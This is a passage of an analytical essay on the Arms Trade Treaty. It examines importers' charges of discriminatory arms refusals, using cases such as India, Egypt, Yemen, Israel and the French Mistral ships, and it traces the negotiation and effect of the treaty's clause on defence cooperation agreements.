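An Indian official could answer that the law itself was unequal. France tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific until January 1996 without losing access to American arms, because it counts as a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes only states that had tested before 1967. An exporter can apply a rule evenly and still treat buyers unequally if the rule distinguishes between them by something other than their recent conduct. The Arms Trade Treaty's duty of non-discrimination would not obviously have helped India, since it governs how exporters carry out that treaty, not what other laws they pass.

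Kanwal Sibal, a former Indian foreign secretary, gave an example closer to the definition. He wrote in the Indian Defence Review after the vote that exporters had cited human rights when withholding equipment India wanted to use against infiltrators into Jammu and Kashmir. One can compare customers' human rights records, and many governments with poor records buy arms. But Sibal named no supplier, item or year, so nobody can check whether another buyer got what India was refused.

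Sibal also worried about sales with conditions attached. Before refusing a sale, an exporter must consider measures that could lower the risk, and the treaty's examples include confidence-building measures, such as agreements between rivals to warn each other of military exercises. Sibal saw this as an opening for outside powers to intervene in India's dispute with Pakistan, where the United States had already discreetly promoted such measures. An exporter could then sell two buyers the same aircraft but require only one of them to make a concession to its neighbour, and this unequal treatment would not appear in a count of refusals.

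### The American hold on arms for Egypt

Egypt, another abstaining state, lost part of its American arms supply six months after the vote. The army had removed President Mohamed Morsi on 3 July 2013, and on 14 August security forces killed more than 800 people while clearing a protest camp in Cairo. On 9 October the United States announced that it would hold back F-16 fighters, Apache helicopters, kits for M1A1 tanks and Harpoon anti-ship missiles, along with $260 million in cash aid. It kept providing spare parts, training, and help with counterterrorism and security in the Sinai peninsula. It would not deliver the large weapons until there was credible progress towards an elected civilian government.

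Whether that was discriminatory depends on the American criterion. In the same month, the Pentagon notified Congress of planned sales of missiles and bombs, worth about $10.8 billion, to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Neither country had an elected government or was moving towards one, so a requirement that buyers have elected civilian rulers does not explain why Egypt had to wait and the two monarchies did not. An American official could instead describe the delay as a response to a coup and a mass killing. Nothing comparable had just happened in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, so on that description the buyers' records differ and the charge of discrimination fails.

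I think the way the hold ended is more damaging to the official explanation. In March 2015 the White House released 12 F-16s, 20 Harpoons and the parts for up to 125 tanks, citing American national security. By then Egypt had elected the general who led the coup as president, but it had no sitting parliament. If the United States could drop the condition when its interests changed, it was never weighing that condition alone.

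The treaty had no legal role in this. The United States had signed it two weeks before announcing the hold but has never ratified it, and the treaty did not take effect until December 2014. The American refusal also did not bind other countries. In February 2015 Egypt ordered 24 Rafale fighters from France, which by then was a party to the treaty and had to assess the same coup and killings.

### What the refusal figures can and cannot show

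Cases like these cannot show how common discrimination is. The Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026), which covers all member states, records 31,444 arms export licences in 2024 and 104 refusals, or roughly one refusal for every 300 licences. It also gives approximate counts of how often governments cited each of the eight common criteria. These counts add up to more than 104 because one refusal can cite several criteria.

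| Criterion | Subject | Times cited in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sanctions and other international obligations | 7 |
| 2 | Human rights and the laws of war | 18 |
| 3 | Tension or conflict inside the buyer's country | 19 |
| 4 | Peace and stability in the buyer's region | 45 |
| 5 | Security of EU members and their allies | 1 |
| 6 | The buyer's conduct towards other states, including on terrorism | 7 |
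| 7 | Risk that the arms end up in other hands | 50 |
| 8 | The buyer's economic capacity | 0 |

Exporters cite human rights in about one refusal in six. North Korea complained about this ground for refusal, and Sibal said exporters had used it against India. Exporters far more often cite regional stability and the risk that the arms will be diverted.

The reasons also vary with the weapon. Governments refused 24 licences in the category that covers rifles and other small arms, and cited the risk of diversion in 23 cases. They refused nine licences for warships and naval equipment, citing regional stability in eight cases and diversion in none. Rifles are much easier to divert than warships, and one would expect the reasons to fit the goods less closely if the criteria were only pretexts. But politics may still have influenced the naval refusals, because "regional stability" is the criterion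 that depends most on which side of a regional quarrel the exporter favours.

Exporters differ more than their common rules would suggest. Germany issued 5,678 licences and refused 52, half of all the refusals. France issued 3,728 and refused 21, and Italy issued 2,569 and refused one. Spain and Sweden issued 4,749 between them and refused none. Germany cited diversion in 27 of its refusals and France in two; France most often cited regional stability. Different companies apply to sell different things to different places, so these figures don't prove that Germany and Spain would disagree about the same buyer.

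The Council of the European Union itself points out a more basic problem. Companies usually know what their government will refuse and don't apply, so a low number of refusals does not show how restrictive a policy is. The buyer treated most harshly could even have the fewest refusals. Suppose officials let it be known that one government will get nothing, and companies stop applying to sell to it. That government will have no refusals, while a favoured customer with hundreds of applications will have a few.

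The EU has arms embargoes on China, Sudan, Myanmar, Belarus and Russia, five of the 23 states that abstained. Four of the embargoes predate the 2013 vote, and the EU imposed the one on Russia in 2014 in response to its actions in Ukraine. An embargo generally forbids licences, so companies have little reason to apply, and the strictest treatment an exporter can give may result in very few recorded refusals. The EU also publishes refusals for each destination, but a low figure for Oman, for example, could mean either that European governments trust Oman or that companies have stopped applying for licences to sell there.

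Statistical studies can avoid this difficulty by looking at who receives arms. *The Organized Hypocrisy of Ethical Foreign Policy* (2010), by Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer, compared major weapons exports from the United States, Britain, France and Germany between 1992 and 2004 with the buyers' human rights records and political systems. On the whole, these exporters did not favour governments with better records. Britain was, if anything, more likely to supply governments that abused human rights, and France and the United States were more likely to supply autocracies.

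The data suggest that in those years a government refused weapons on human rights grounds could often have found another buyer with a similar record that received them, though they don't show that any particular refusal was discriminatory. They end nine years before the vote, so they describe the arms trade the treaty was meant to change and cannot show whether it did.

There seems to be no clear public example of an exporter refusing arms to one of the 23 abstaining states and naming the Arms Trade Treaty as its reason. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because governments seldom publish individual refusals, and the treaty requires annual reports on exports and imports but not on denials. Officials also tend to cite their own domestic or EU rules. An EU state's refusal on human rights grounds is recorded under criterion 2 of the EU's arms export rules, whether or not the official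 was thinking of the treaty's Article 7. Canada wrote the treaty's risk criteria into its own export law in 2019, so its officials can cite that law instead. Still, an excuse has to be stated to be useful, so if exporters valued the treaty as one, some of them would probably have cited it openly by now.

### Double standards in Yemen and Gaza

Anna Stavrianakis, who studies the arms trade at the University of Sussex, argues that the abstaining states' objections had merit even where their motives were poor. Her essay for E-International Relations' *Progressives, Pariahs and Sceptics* sorts the objections of abstaining and opposing states into three themes: law as a cover for political decisions, Western double standards, and an unequal world military order. China, for example, wanted to exclude criteria that were "political, controversial or discriminatory". Russia's deputy defence minister,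 Anatoly Antonov, called the treaty's humanitarian slant a poorly disguised tool against competitors.

Stavrianakis accepts that many of these governments had bad human rights records, that some of their arguments were probably tactical (Russia was under heavy criticism for arming Assad at the time), and that most states of the global South voted for the treaty. But she argues that Western governments deserve the same scepticism, because they too have armed authoritarian rulers and rebel groups.

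Stavrianakis goes further in her academic paper *Legitimizing liberal militarism* (2016), which argues that the treaty helps Western exporters justify what they already do. Britain and the United States point to national rules stricter than the treaty's, and the resulting reputation for high standards protects individual sales from scrutiny. Her example is Egypt, which could complain of losing American weapons in 2013 but which she believes Western exporters supplied too freely.

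Stavrianakis (2018), in *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, added that the treaty ignores what states buy from their own industries. This omission contributes to unequal treatment because a government that imports combat aircraft has to satisfy a foreign ministry that it will use them lawfully, while one that builds its own does not. Sibal likewise traced India's discomfort to its failure to build an adequate arms industry.

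The war in Yemen is the test case that Stavrianakis and other critics raise most often. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began bombing the Houthi movement in March 2015, and its aircraft hit markets, hospitals and a funeral hall. In *Arming Ukraine* (2022), Stavrianakis said that Western states had armed the coalition for seven years in violation of the treaty, and so had little standing to defend a rules-based order against Russia.

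A violation of the treaty is hard to establish. The United States is not a party, so the charge could apply only to parties such as Britain and France. In June 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled against the British government for a fault in its reasoning. Ministers had licensed arms for Saudi Arabia without trying to decide whether past coalition strikes had broken the laws of war. The government then made that assessment, concluded that any violations had been isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in July 2020. An exporter that interprets "overriding risk" in its own favor can probably defend that conclusion.

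Arms sales can be legal and still reflect a double standard if the seller refuses another buyer for similar conduct. The obvious comparison with Yemen is Syria, where Western governments condemned Russia for arming an air force that bombed hospitals and markets, and the EU banned arms sales. A minister could honestly think the differences between the two wars decisive, since Yemen's recognized government had asked the coalition to intervene and Assad's forces killed far more civilians. But a minister who says repeated strikes on civilians are enough to rule out one buyer needs to explain why they did not rule out the other, and "isolated incidents" is a weak explanation for a pattern that lasted years.

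Yemen supports Stavrianakis's account fairly well, but the fault it shows is leniency toward a friendly customer, Saudi Arabia, which was one of the abstaining states. Qatar also abstained, and *UK arms exports in 2024* (2026), a report by the British group Campaign Against Arms Trade, objects to the British government's efforts to sell Typhoon combat aircraft to both countries. Abstaining did not cut either government off from Western suppliers. The commercial interest of exporters worked in favour of at least these two wealthy buyers.

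Exporters sometimes restrict arms sales even to close partners. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 arms export licences for Israel, because it saw a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment in serious violations of the laws of war in Gaza. Israel is a much closer partner of Britain than most of the abstaining states are.

But Britain made an exception for parts of the F-35 fighter, which British companies send to an international pool that Israel draws on. Ministers argued that they could not withhold parts from Israel alone, and that disrupting the whole programme would harm the security of Britain's allies. In June 2025 the High Court rejected a challenge by Al-Haq, a Palestinian rights group, and left the question to ministers and Parliament. The exception is better evidence for Stavrianakis than the licences that stayed in force. Britain identified a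 serious risk but kept supplying the parts, for a reason that applied only because Israel belonged to an allied production programme. Indonesia or Sri Lanka, buying from outside such a programme, could not have benefited from that argument.

Other European governments also kept licensing arms exports to Israel. Middle East Eye's *France top arms exporter to Israel in 2024, according to EU data* (2026) put the value of 2024 licences at $424 million for France, $198 million for Germany and $133 million for Greece. Most of the French licences covered parts and military software. Licensed goods may not have been delivered, and the totals don't show how each government assessed the risk.

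Britain and the EU ban arms sales to Sudan, which abstained on the treaty and whose army has been at war since 2023 with a militia called the Rapid Support Forces. CAAT objects to British arms sales to the United Arab Emirates because of the Emirates' role in arming that militia, a role the Emirati government denies. If the ban is meant to keep weapons out of Sudan's war, that is also a reason not to supply a government that passes weapons to one side. Sudan could fairly call this treatment unequal, but that would be a poor argument for selling it arms.

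### The freedom exporters already had

Defenders of the treaty reply to the fear of discriminatory denial that exporters could already refuse any buyer before 2013, for any reason or none. On this view, the treaty restrains a power exporters already had.

The Indian and Egyptian cases support the claim that exporters already had the power to refuse buyers before the treaty. The United States cut off India under US law fifteen years before the vote, and held back Egypt's aircraft before the treaty was in force. Sibal's example of equipment for Kashmir must also have come from before the treaty, since Sibal was writing just after its adoption. EU governments had been legally bound since December 2008 by the common criteria in the Council of the European Union's Common Position. Those criteria already covered human rights and regional stability, so they gave European officials a respectable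 ground for refusing India more than four years before the vote.

The claim that the treaty restrains this power is much weaker, because no article obliges an exporter to sell. Leaving out such a duty may be right for a treaty about human suffering, but it means a buyer worried about political refusals gained very little.

Sibal answers the argument from prior freedom by distinguishing the power to refuse a sale from the justification for refusing it. In the Indian Defence Review, he wrote that the duty to assess peace and security gives exporters "legal cover" for judgments that really depend on their relations with the buyer and their wider interests. This is plausible. When an exporter refuses a sale for political reasons, the buyer may take its next order elsewhere or retaliate in an unrelated negotiation, and the exporter's own manufacturers will complain. A minister who can say that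 a treaty left no choice may face less of this backlash, and may also have a better defence if the buyer demands compensation for a cancelled order. If so, exporters will presumably refuse more often.

The treaty would most help an exporter refuse a sale if it had no detailed export law before, or if it wanted its refusal to look like more than a national preference. Exporters with their own export laws could already cite them as a reason to refuse. In 1998 American officials could truthfully tell India that the Glenn Amendment left them no choice. In 2013 the United States hardly looked for such a justification and said openly that it wanted a different government in Cairo.

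India could dismiss the Glenn Amendment as an American rule that served American interests. It would have more trouble dismissing a standard that 154 states had voted for, and still more if it had voted for the standard too. Seen this way, India's abstention was a sensible response to the danger Sibal described. Staying out could not stop an exporter from refusing to sell to India, but it let India say that it had never accepted the standard the exporter applied.

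The record so far suggests that the cover has been more useful for justifying sales than refusals. Britain defended its exports to Saudi Arabia by pointing to the rigour of its controls, which is the use of law that Stavrianakis describes. Sibal similarly complained that Western countries always present their own arms transfers as good for peace and Russia's as destabilizing, and suspected that the treaty's American and British backers mainly wanted a way to impede Russian and Chinese sales. India bought most of its imported arms from Russia, so obstruction of Russian sales would have been a bigger danger to it than a British refusal to sell.

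The United States used a different instrument to put pressure on Russia's customers, a 2017 law that threatened sanctions on anyone who made large arms purchases from Russia. Under this law, it sanctioned the Chinese and Turkish procurement agencies for buying S-400 air defence missiles. It did not sanction India, which ordered the same missiles in 2018 and began to receive them in 2021.

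## Cancelled contracts and the clause on defence agreements

A refusal costs a buyer much more once the buyer has signed a contract and paid an advance. India's most specific objection to the treaty concerned this situation. Its chief negotiator, Sujata Mehta, raised the objection at the opening and close of the final conference, and again after the vote. Mehta (2013) said in *India Opposes ATT, Abstains in Vote* that India could not accept a treaty that let exporting states take "unilateral force majeure measures" against importing states "without consequences".

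Force majeure is a contract rule that excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing. The usual examples are wars and earthquakes, but arms contracts often add the loss of an export licence. If a government withdraws the licence, the manufacturer can no longer ship legally, so it declares force majeure and owes no penalty. The buyer bears any loss that the contract doesn't assign to the manufacturer.

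### What a cancellation costs the buyer

Suppose a government orders six patrol ships from a shipyard in Eastland for $600 million. It pays $200 million in advance and spends $50 million on docks and training that suit only these ships. The contract sets a penalty of $60 million if the shipyard fails to deliver. Eastland then withdraws the shipyard's export licence, and the cheapest replacement ships cost $680 million. The buyer's loss depends on the contract's terms on licences and advances.

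| Buyer's costs, in millions of dollars | Seller liable | Seller excused, returns the advance | Seller excused, keeps $90 million for work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted docks and training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Extra price of replacement ships | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Advance not returned | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Penalty received | −60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total loss | 70 | 130 | 220 |

The buyer also has to wait years for the replacements, perhaps during the crisis for which it wanted the ships.

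The shipyard can fairly say that Eastland's government chose to stop the delivery, and the government owes nothing under the contract because it never signed it. This makes the rule look worse to an arms buyer than to a wheat buyer whose supplier has lost a harvest. The arms seller is excused by a decision of its own government, which may also own the shipyard.

All of this could happen without a treaty. The treaty could make a difference when the exporting government has itself promised delivery, as the seller or in an agreement with the buyer's government. That government cannot easily call its own decision an event beyond its control. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, force majeure applies only when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes performance materially impossible, and not when the state itself brought the situation about. If a treaty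 required the government to refuse the export, it could instead argue that it had no lawful choice. A buyer that had joined the same treaty would find this hard to dispute.

India wanted to stop suppliers from using the treaty to avoid claims over cancelled arms contracts, a narrower demand than a right to receive the weapons. The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, explained after the vote that an exporter may end an arms contract, but the importer may then claim whatever the contract provides. Under the rule India wanted, Eastland could still have kept the ships, but it could not have cited the treaty to avoid the $60 million penalty.

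### How protection for contracts disappeared

In its written views of 30 March 2012, India asked more broadly that the treaty not apply retrospectively or "affect pre-existing agreements in any manner". Prakash (2013), in *India's Security Interests and the Arms Trade Treaty*, linked this request to India's dependence on imports for about 70 per cent of its defence needs.

Four months later, the United Nations' *The draft of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2012) included a clause on the subject, Article 5(2). Greene's *Accommodating the major 'sceptical' states in the ATT* (2012) reports that India was insisting on the clause in the last days of the July conference, and that a number of other states already regarded it as a serious loophole.

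The final conference went through three more drafts, dated 20, 22 and 27 March in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from ATT negotiating conference II* (2013). Prizeman's *Legal scrubbing with some substantial washing* (2013) describes the first as essentially a "legal scrub" of the July text. The second still left Article 5(2) unchanged, as Acheson's *The second draft* (2013) reported with some exasperation. In the third, annexed to the United Nations' *Draft decision* (2013), the clause had become Article 26. The General Assembly adopted that text the following week.

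| Text | What the clause protected | Whose agreements | Other obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's views, 30 March 2012 | "pre-existing agreements" | Not specified | The treaty should not apply retrospectively |
| Draft of 26 July 2012 | "contractual obligations under defence cooperation agreements" | Those "concluded by States Parties" | The treaty "shall not prejudice" them |
| Draft of 20 March 2013 | Essentially as in July | Essentially as in July | Essentially as in July |
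| Draft of 22 March 2013 | Reported as unchanged | Reported as unchanged | Reported as unchanged |
| Draft of 27 March 2013 and final Article 26 | "defence cooperation agreements" | Those "concluded between States Parties" | Protected only where "consistent with this Treaty" |

The negotiators therefore seem to have removed the protection for contracts at some point between 22 and 27 March. Two other changes also mattered to India. The negotiators replaced "concluded by", which could have covered an agreement between a party and a state outside the treaty, with "concluded between", which requires both governments to have joined. They also limited the protection for a party's other international obligations to those consistent with the treaty.

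It is harder to establish who wanted the contract wording removed. The Hindu blamed "a group of key western states" and said the rejection came at the last minute. In a report from the Indian news agency PTI, carried by the Deccan Herald, unnamed sources said that "a couple of Western arms exporters" had opposed India's clause, which had "barely survived". Neither newspaper named a country. The United Nations conference report (2013) records that Ambassador Dell Higgie of New Zealand led the informal talks on the treaty's relationship with other agreements, but not what each delegation said there.

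The evidence about who opposed the clause as a whole is better. *A meaningful ATT is our “overriding” priority* (Acheson, 2013) reports that on 20 March the European Union, the Caribbean Community and 14 individual states called for the clause to be revised or deleted. The 14 included Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, all of which sell arms, and the EU also represented France and Germany. This list fits the Indian account fairly well, but it also included Liberia, Liechtenstein and Iceland, which had no arms manufacturers to protect from penalties. The United States, which Indian officials blamed for much of the draft, was not on the list.

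### The campaigners' opposite complaint

Most opponents of the clause feared that it would protect shipments that ought to stop. Liechtenstein's delegate compared it to writing a 25-article treaty and then adding an article that said "No, we were just kidding!" If two governments could put their obligations under a defence cooperation agreement ahead of the treaty, they could "contract out" of the treaty's rules by signing one. Iran, which voted against the treaty, also objected to the clause as a loophole for continuing harmful supplies.

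The July wording gave them reason to worry. Six days before the final conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2013) pointed out that the clause's opening sentence had two possible meanings. It could mean that the treaty left stricter obligations in place, such as a regional ban on certain exports, which would be harmless, or that the treaty gave way to weaker or conflicting ones. Under the second reading, an exporter that had promised ammunition to an ally might say that the promise came first, even after finding an overriding risk that the ally would use it against civilians.

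Defenders of the clause pointed to the draft's Article 24, which allowed states to make further arms trade agreements only if these were compatible with the treaty. Acheson, who followed the talks for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, replied that this would make Article 5(2) unnecessary. That was a good objection to the clause's opening sentence, but not to its sentence about contracts, which still had a purpose if it governed who paid for a cancellation. India maintained that agreements signed in accordance with the treaty did not create a loophole, and that protecting them restored some balance between exporters and importers.

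The two sides disagreed about what it would mean to keep a contractual obligation in force. The contract for the patrol ships includes an obligation to deliver the ships and another to pay $60 million if they do not arrive. India's case was strongest for preserving the obligation to pay, but the July draft did not separate the two. Writing in the daily conference bulletin (Acheson, Butler and colleagues 2013), Acheson objected that some importers' proposals would effectively compel exporters to transfer arms. A duty to deliver would do that, whereas a duty to pay would put pressure on the exporter without compelling a transfer. A finance ministry facing a large penalty may be less willing to treat a risk as "overriding".

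The final text has no provision on compensation. The negotiators could have required exporters to refuse dangerous shipments without affecting the buyer's right to a refund or compensation. That would have answered India's objection without requiring anyone to deliver weapons.

### What Article 26(2) protects

Article 26(2) prevents a party from citing the treaty to void a defence cooperation agreement with another party, meaning to treat it as having no legal effect. A government can refuse a shipment of missiles without voiding the agreement, because the provisions on training, joint production and future orders remain in force. Such agreements typically leave the weapons, prices and delivery dates to separate contracts, so most of a buyer's money is in contracts that the clause does not cover.

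The clause also does not do what the campaigners feared. The first paragraph of Article 26 protects only obligations that are consistent with the treaty, so a promise to supply arms does not override the duty to refuse them. Alley reads the article this way in *Firing Blanks*, where the agreements survive but the obligations under them must remain consistent with the treaty. An exporter might still argue that the second paragraph stands alone, since it does not repeat the condition. But that would show only that the agreement was still valid, and a valid agreement does not permit a shipment that Article 6 or 7 forbids.

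*Article 26* (2021), a legal commentary on the provision, says that India largely drove it and that it was one of the main "battlegrounds" of the negotiations, but concludes that its effects on the treaty's implementation would appear to be minimal. The text supports that conclusion because the clause restricts only the reason an exporter gives for ending an agreement. The exporter can instead cite its own law, a change in policy or the agreement's termination clause.

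India did not join the treaty, so its agreements with parties fall outside the clause, which covers only agreements "between States Parties". But its officials don't seem to have expected much harm from staying out. After India rejected the final draft, the Deccan Herald reported that New Delhi was confident the treaty would not affect its existing or future defence agreements. Mehta had told the conference that India would take its own measures to keep its agreements and contracts stable.

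### Reassessing a licence already granted

Under Article 7(7) of the treaty, an exporting state that becomes aware of new relevant information after granting a licence "is encouraged to reassess the authorization", after consulting the importing state if appropriate. The state does not have to reassess, and the article does not specify what should follow if it does.

Earlier drafts went further than the final version, which dropped the words about suspending and revoking licences. Under the July 2012 draft, an exporter that learned of an overriding risk "may suspend or revoke" the licence, and India called the insertion of that paragraph "particularly unacceptable". The draft of 22 March 2013 apparently made reassessment mandatory, since Acheson (2013), in *A tale of two treaties*, complained that the next draft had made it voluntary. Control Arms (2013) objected that the 22 March draft merely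 encouraged states to suspend or revoke licences and wanted it to say that they "shall" do so. The two accounts are compatible if that draft required exporters to reassess a licence but let them decide whether to suspend or revoke it.

Formally, this was a gain for importers, though exporters kept whatever power to revoke licences their national laws gave them. It also weakens the defence that India feared, because if Eastland withdraws a valid licence for the patrol ships, it cannot truthfully tell the buyer that Article 7(7) required it to. The rule that Control Arms wanted could have stopped more deliveries that would cause harm, but it would also have given Eastland that excuse.

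India's fear is more realistic for contracts that need more than one licence. A buyer might order 40 aircraft over eight years, with a new licence needed for each batch and more for spare parts. If the exporter finds an overriding risk after delivering 20 aircraft, Article 7(3) forbids it from licensing the rest. The exporter could say, correctly, that the treaty required it to stop. The buyer would have only half the aircraft it ordered, and it could not collect a penalty if the contract excuses the seller when it cannot get a licence.

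### The warships France did not deliver

Russia, which later abstained on the treaty, agreed in June 2011 to buy two Mistral-class helicopter carriers from France for about €1.2 billion. The contract followed an agreement between the two governments that January. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine. On 25 November 2014, with the first ship ready, President François Hollande suspended its delivery, saying the situation in eastern Ukraine did not permit it.

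France made the decision alone and then had to negotiate compensation with Russia. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in May 2015 that France had offered to repay about €785 million and that Russia put its costs and losses at €1.16 billion. On 5 August the two governments settled on roughly €950 million. About €893 million of this refunded Russia's advance payments, and the rest covered expenses such as training the crews. France kept the ships and soon sold them for about the same amount to Egypt, which had also abstained on the treaty.

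In the table, a buyer whose seller is excused gets back only its advance. Russia did better because it also recovered some of its other spending, but it still did not get the ships after waiting years for them. France had to pay to maintain the ships and remove Russian equipment from them.

The treaty played no visible part in the decision, for which Hollande gave only a political reason. France had ratified it in April 2014, but it took effect only on 24 December, a month after Hollande suspended the delivery. Article 26(2) could not have protected the 2011 agreement, since Russia never joined the treaty. The EU's arms embargo on Russia did not require France to stop the delivery either, because it exempted contracts signed before August 2014.

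The case shows that an exporter could break a large contract without relying on the treaty, and that doing so could be expensive. It is weaker evidence of how an ordinary importer would be treated. France was trying to sell combat aircraft to several governments at the time, including India and Egypt, and a reputation for keeping customers' deposits would have hurt those sales. France also expected to keep negotiating with Russia. Sri Lanka or Laos could not have counted on the same treatment.

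Canada's cancellation of exports to Turkey is closer to what India described, because Canada was already a party to the treaty. In April 2021 it cancelled permits for drone sensors after concluding that Azerbaijan had used them in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, contrary to Turkey's assurances. A witness later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the cancellations showed "the regime is working", but complained that potentially political criteria added to the treaty's were making the permit system less predictable (openparliament.ca). Canada had a specific reason to cancel, the diversion of its equipment, and was not acting on a pretext. Turkey had signed the treaty but not ratified it, so it could not have used Article 26(2) even if it had a defence cooperation agreement with Canada.

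After the vote, The Hindu advised India to demand legal assurances of supply in future purchases and to keep countries that refused out of its market. A promise from the manufacturer would not be enough, since the manufacturer can plead that its government withdrew the licence. The buyer would need the exporting government to guarantee a refund and compensation. India bought enough arms to have some chance of getting such a guarantee, but a government buying six patrol ships would probably have to accept the seller's usual terms.

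## What exporters and importers owe, and whose interests the text serves

Importers wanted more from the treaty than protection for their contracts. Many called the text unbalanced, some because it gave importers too many duties and others because it gave them too few rights. The United Nations' *Absence of Global Standards for Arms Trade ‘Defies Explanation’* (2013), which summarizes the opening speeches of the final conference, records both complaints. Syria's delegate objected to the duties, saying that importing countries would be the main subject of the treaty, and also said that it would strengthen the rights of powerful states. India asked for a balance of obligations but proposed to achieve it by strengthening importers' rights.

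A state can do well on duties and badly on rights, so each needs its own test. The table sets out Articles 5 to 13 of the text the UN General Assembly adopted.

| Article | The exporting state must | The importing state must | The importing state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Implementation | Run a control system with a control list, responsible authorities and a contact point; apply the treaty without discrimination | Do the same | A general promise of even-handed treatment |
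| 6: Prohibitions | Not authorize transfers that would break embargoes or its treaty obligations, or that it knows would serve atrocities | Do the same for imports, because "transfer" includes import | Nothing specific |
| 7: Export assessment | Assess the risks, consider ways to reduce them, refuse if a risk is overriding, and license before export | Nothing | Information about a licence, within the exporter's laws, practices and policies; consultation on a reassessment, "if appropriate" |
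| 8: Import | Nothing | Give the exporter information on request; be able to regulate imports where necessary | Permission to ask about pending or granted licences |
| 9: Transit | Regulate transit through its territory, where necessary and feasible | Do the same | Nothing specific |
| 10: Brokering | Regulate brokers under its jurisdiction | Do the same | Nothing specific |
| 11: Diversion | Assess the risk that the arms will reach the wrong hands, and consider ways to reduce it | Help prevent diversion and act on any it detects | Cooperation and information, where appropriate and feasible |
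| 12: Records | Keep records of licences or exports for ten years | Nothing binding | Nothing specific |
| 13: Reports | Report on its control system, and each year on exports | Report on its control system, and each year on imports | Other parties' reports |

Eight paragraphs in these articles put a binding duty on exporters alone (six in Article 7 and one each in Articles 11 and 12). Only two paragraphs, both in Article 8, put such a duty on importers alone. If balance is judged by the number of duties, the treaty favours importers.

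But exporters owe hardly any of those duties to importers. They assess sales, and refuse some, to protect people the weapons might harm, and a refusal hurts the buyer at least as much as the seller. Only one of the eight paragraphs, on sharing information about a licence, mainly serves the buyer, and the exporter's own policies can limit what it shares. So an importer has little reason to treat the exporter's heavier duties as compensation for its lack of rights. It may ask whether it will get its ships and, if not, why, but no article entitles it to the ships or to appeal a refusal.

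A control treaty can include commitments to states that depend on suppliers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its parties to facilitate exchanges of equipment and technology for that purpose. States still argue about access, but those that depend on suppliers can cite this commitment. A similar commitment would be harder to write for arms, because tanks, unlike power reactors, have no agreed peaceful use.

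### Who had to change

Counting duties also leaves out what each state was already doing. Countryman, the American negotiator, told the final conference that his country could join only a treaty that put no new requirements on its exporters. He added that more than 100 states had no system for controlling international arms transfers. Article 5 therefore required almost nothing new of the United States. But a state that buys a few patrol boats and sells no weapons would have to write a control list, appoint a responsible authority and start reporting.

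Although fewer articles apply to importers, many of them may therefore have faced a larger administrative change than the biggest exporters. Bangladesh complained at the conference that the draft contained no specific commitments from developed countries to help. Article 16 of the final text requires each party "in a position to do so" to provide assistance on request, but the treaty does not define when a party is in that position. Denmark announced that it had set aside $1.6 million to help developing countries meet their obligations.

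A government can also be an importer in one deal and an exporter in the next. IDSA's *India abstains and exposes the Arms Trade Treaty*, a commentary from a New Delhi defence institute, projected that India would import about $100 billion of military equipment over ten years. India required foreign suppliers with large contracts to spend at least 30 per cent of each contract's value in India. The commentary estimated that these suppliers would buy $18–21 billion of goods, mostly components, from Indian companies, and warned that the treaty might bar those exports.

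The treaty does not bar them. If India joined, it would have to control exports of parts in a form that allows someone to assemble a complete weapon, and assess the risks before licensing them. India would then have to judge its own customers, so it had reason to dislike the exporter's duties both as a seller and as a buyer.

### The principles and the right to acquire arms

The treaty comes closest to a right to be supplied in one of its eight principles, which is respect for "the legitimate interests of States to acquire conventional arms" for self-defence and peacekeeping, and to produce, export, import and transfer them. The principles are listed between the preamble and Article 1. Indonesia wanted the list to become Article 1 because readers might otherwise think the principles less important than the treaty's goals. Ecuador also objected to their position, according to the United Nations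 record of a committee debate in November 2013. In the same debate, Iran said that the treaty fell short of recognizing an inherent right to acquire arms.

The principles' position in the text matters in law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a preamble is part of the context in which lawyers interpret a treaty's articles, but it does not normally create duties of its own. The principles come after the phrase "Determined to act in accordance with" and before "Have agreed as follows", which introduces the binding articles. Apart from their heading, they therefore look like part of the preamble.

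Indonesia asked for the principles to be mentioned in the articles on implementation, reservations and the treaty's relationship with other agreements, but got only the first. Article 5, on implementation, requires parties to implement the treaty "bearing in mind the principles". An exporter that gave no thought to a buyer's need to defend itself would arguably breach that article, but it could consider that need and still refuse the sale.

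If the principles had become Article 1, a buyer that had joined the treaty and was refused arms could have cited a binding article in its complaint, and an exporter would have found it harder to leave the buyer's defence needs out of its assessment. The exporter still would not have had to sell. Even a right to buy arms would not oblige any particular state to sell them, just as a right to buy a house does not oblige any particular owner to sell one, and the principle as written refers only to interests, which are weaker than rights.

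The change could also have made dangerous sales easier to approve. The United States read "overriding risk" as a test that weighs harm against benefit. A binding article on the interest in acquiring arms would have strengthened that reading, giving exporters more freedom to approve a sale to a government that was shelling its own towns. The same article would have protected the interest in exporting arms, so sellers could have cited it too.

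Indonesia also wanted the principles to include a right to territorial integrity. It argued that in an internal conflict a state has a right and a duty to protect civilians and hold its territory together. The final list only requires states to refrain from force against the territorial integrity of others. That wording doesn't explicitly support a government fighting separatists, although such a government can still rely on the principle of non-intervention in domestic affairs.

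Ecuador abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, but it eventually accepted the placement of the principles. It joined in February 2026 without attaching a declaration.

### Production, foreign bases and gifts

The treaty does not limit how many weapons a state may make. In the November debate, Pakistan, which had voted for the treaty, called this a serious omission. Its delegate argued that buyers acquire arms for security while producers make and sell them for commercial and political reasons, so a treaty that does not cover "excessive production" addresses only part of the problem. Tanzania had warned in March that the treaty should not let states freely manufacture and stockpile weapons on the pretext that they were not for trade.

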